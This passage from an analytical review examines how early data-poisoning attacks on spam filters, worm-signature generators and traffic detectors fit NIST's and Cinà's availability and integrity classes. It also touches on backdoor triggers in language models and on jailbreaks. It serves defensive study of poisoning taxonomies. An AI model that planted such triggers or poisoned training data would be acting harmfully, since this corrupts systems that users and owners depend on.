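The report classifies the first poisoning attacks in security as availability attacks, and gives Perdisci and colleagues' fake flows and Nelson and colleagues' attack on SpamBayes as examples. It dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, although Stern and colleagues had poisoned a spam filter with common words in 2004.

The SpamBayes attack did increase false positives, as described, but the description covers only the dictionary attack, not the focused attack from the same paper.

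The fake flows are harder to classify. They let worms past Polygraph's conjunction and token-subsequence signatures, which the Berkeley group would have called an integrity violation. NIST's availability label makes sense under its own definition, because the attack aimed to stop Polygraph from producing any useful signature.

Vassilev and colleagues also call both attacks white-box, meaning that the attacker knew the algorithm, features, training data and model. This overstates what the attackers needed. The dictionary attacker needed only a list of words in the victim's language. Perdisci and colleagues' attacker had to know how Polygraph worked, but estimated which strings were common without seeing its innocuous pool.

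The report describes Nelson and colleagues' defence accurately but expands its acronym, RONI, as "Region of Non-Interest" instead of "Reject On Negative Impact". It also correctly describes ANTIDOTE, Rubinstein and colleagues' defence for the PCA traffic detector, but places it among the defences against backdoors and never assigns the attack on that detector to a class.

It cites neither Barreno and colleagues' 2006 taxonomy nor *Paragraph*. It credits only later frameworks, including Biggio and Roli's, which built on the Berkeley group's work.

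### Three early cases under the current definitions

#### The dictionary attack

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is still an availability attack, because it disrupts the filter for all its users. Whether it also increases total test error depends on how much of the mail is spam. In Nelson's tests with about 1,000 training messages, SpamBayes correctly labelled 97% of ham and 80% of spam before the attack. With 1% of the training set poisoned using the Usenet word list, it correctly labelled 47% of ham and at least 98% of spam.

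If "unsure" labels count as errors and half of the incoming mail is spam, the attack lowers the share of correct labels from 88.5% to about 73%. If nine tenths is spam, the attack raises the share from about 82% to about 93%. Measured by total error, the attack would then have improved the filter, even though the filter now failed to recognise more than half of its users' legitimate mail.

#### The focused attack

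The focused attack fits the current definition of targeted poisoning because it makes the filter misclassify one chosen message and has little effect on other messages. Cinà and colleagues and NIST treat targeted poisoning as an integrity violation, so the attack, which the Berkeley group called an availability attack, now falls under integrity.

Under Biggio and Roli's definitions, by contrast, the focused attack could still count as a targeted availability attack. It denies a service to one legitimate user and doesn't help anything evade detection, and their definitions treat whether an attack is targeted separately from whether it violates availability or integrity.

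Cinà and colleagues write in their survey that targeted poisoning "only appeared in 2017", but Nelson and colleagues published the focused attack in 2008. Barreno and colleagues' attack on the sphere detector is even older. It gets one chosen intrusion accepted, yet the survey lists it among the first indiscriminate attacks.

Cinà and colleagues criticise some newer work for designing and testing targeted attacks on exactly the same input, which a real attacker may not know in advance. The 2008 experiments by Nelson and colleagues avoided this weakness because their attacker guessed only some of the words in the target email.

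#### The attack on the PCA detector

Rubinstein and colleagues' attacker adds chaff to one route to hide a later flood on it. This is arguably an availability attack because it can ruin the detector. With 20% chaff from the locally informed attacker, the detector was little better than guessing at telling floods from normal traffic. NIST's report also lists a similar attack, on detectors in industrial control systems, as availability poisoning. In that attack, the attacker imitates corrupted sensor signals during training so that later attacks go unnoticed.

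The case for calling this an integrity attack is stronger. The researchers poisoned one route at a time and tested for floods on that route, so the poor results don't show that the detector failed everywhere. Customers' traffic also keeps flowing, because the attacker wants the detector to miss the flood. The flood denies service to its victim, but the poisoning only hides the flood. The attack is therefore targeted poisoning, with floods on one route as the target.

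A successful integrity attack would barely raise a detector's total error. If the detector misses one five-minute flood in a week, it misclassifies one of 2,016 five-minute windows, an error of 0.05%.

Like a backdoor attack, this attack also requires control of both training data, to send the chaff, and test data, to send the flood, although Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require both.

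The pseudospam attack on SpamBayes is even closer to a backdoor. The header that the filter learns to associate with legitimate mail works like what was later called a trigger, though NIST's report dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017.

### What the newer meanings gain and lose

False positives and false negatives describe errors well when there are two classes and one of them is hostile. A classifier with k classes can make k(k − 1) kinds of error. Biggio and Roli describe tests on a robot that recognises 28 objects and can therefore make 756 kinds of error. None of these is naturally a false positive, but researchers can still distinguish an attacker who wants errors on all objects from one who wants errors on only one object.

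The newer terms also apply to models that write text, even when there is no single correct answer to compare the output with. Under NIST's definition, an attacker violates the integrity of such a model by interfering with it so that its output serves the attacker's purpose. For example, poisoned training data could make a model summarise documents wrongly whenever they contain a certain word. NIST adds a fourth goal for generative models, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around restrictions set by the model's owner. Without this category, a jailbreak that makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions might be hard to classify, because the system may remain available and accurate.

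The newer terms no longer distinguish errors by who suffers from them. In the earlier example of 600 spam and 400 legitimate messages, a dictionary attack made the filter miss 10 spam messages and block 144 legitimate ones. An attack that made it miss 144 spam messages and block 10 legitimate ones would produce the same total of 154 errors. If losing a legitimate email is ten times as bad as receiving a spam, as Graham thought, the first attack does about six times as much harm.

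"Integrity" has also become less informative. The Berkeley group used it for attacks that let hostile input through. It now covers targeted poisoning, which can either get an intrusion past a detector or make a filter block a legitimate message, such as a company's bid. A defender has to test the system on known attacks to detect the first, and on legitimate messages like the one at risk to detect the second.

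### Whether the distinction is useful

Vassilev and colleagues give practical reasons for the current classes. They note that availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance measures such as accuracy, because it makes a model much worse overall. Targeted poisoning affects too few inputs to show up in those measures, and they call it "notoriously challenging to defend against".

Cinà and colleagues give a similar reason. A company that pays someone else to train its model will normally check the model's accuracy before using it. A model with many general errors would fail this check, but one with a backdoor could pass. The class of an attack also rules out some defences. For instance, a defender can't reconstruct a trigger if the attack doesn't use one.

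The early results with RONI support this argument. RONI stopped the dictionary attack but mostly missed the focused attack, and the current classes separate the two.

The 2025 edition introduced an index that gives each type of attack its own identifier. Vassilev said in a presentation on the edition that the index would allow precise references to attacks and defences, and help companies build products that check compliance. The index lists clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker can't choose the labels, under both availability and integrity poisoning. NIST's web page for the report notes an error on the page where the index begins.

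The case against a sharp distinction comes partly from the same survey. Cinà and colleagues show that one optimisation problem covers all three of their classes. In simplified form, the attacker chooses the poisoned data to maximise

a × (loss on ordinary inputs) + b × (loss on target inputs)

where the loss measures how far the trained model is from the correct answers. For indiscriminate poisoning, a = 1 and b = 0. For targeted poisoning, a = −1 and b = 1, because the attacker wants errors on the targets and good performance elsewhere. Backdoor poisoning uses the same weights, but the target inputs contain the trigger.

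An attacker could also set a = 0 and b = 1, aiming to have the targets misclassified regardless of what happens to anything else. This could leave the rest of the system intact or ruin it, so the attack's class would depend on a side effect. Cinà and colleagues conclude that faster ways of solving the shared problem could make all three kinds of attack more effective, but not that the classes should be dropped.

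The line between targeted and indiscriminate attacks can also be unclear when an attack has many targets. Matthew Jagielski and colleagues designed attacks on a subpopulation, meaning all inputs that share certain features. Both the survey and NIST's report class these attacks as targeted. But a subpopulation could be all email from one company, or all legitimate email in English. An attack on all legitimate English email would be much the same as the dictionary attack, and neither work specifies how large a group must be before an attack on it becomes indiscriminate.

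Newsome and colleagues' correlated outlier attack is as hard to classify under the newer definitions as it was under the Berkeley ones, because its effect depends on the defender's threshold. It can ruin a worm signature completely or block only one uncommon type of request.

Backdoors in language models can also violate both integrity and availability. Souly and colleagues' backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger and left its other answers normal. NIST classifies backdoors as integrity attacks, but this one also denies service to anyone whose prompt contains the trigger.
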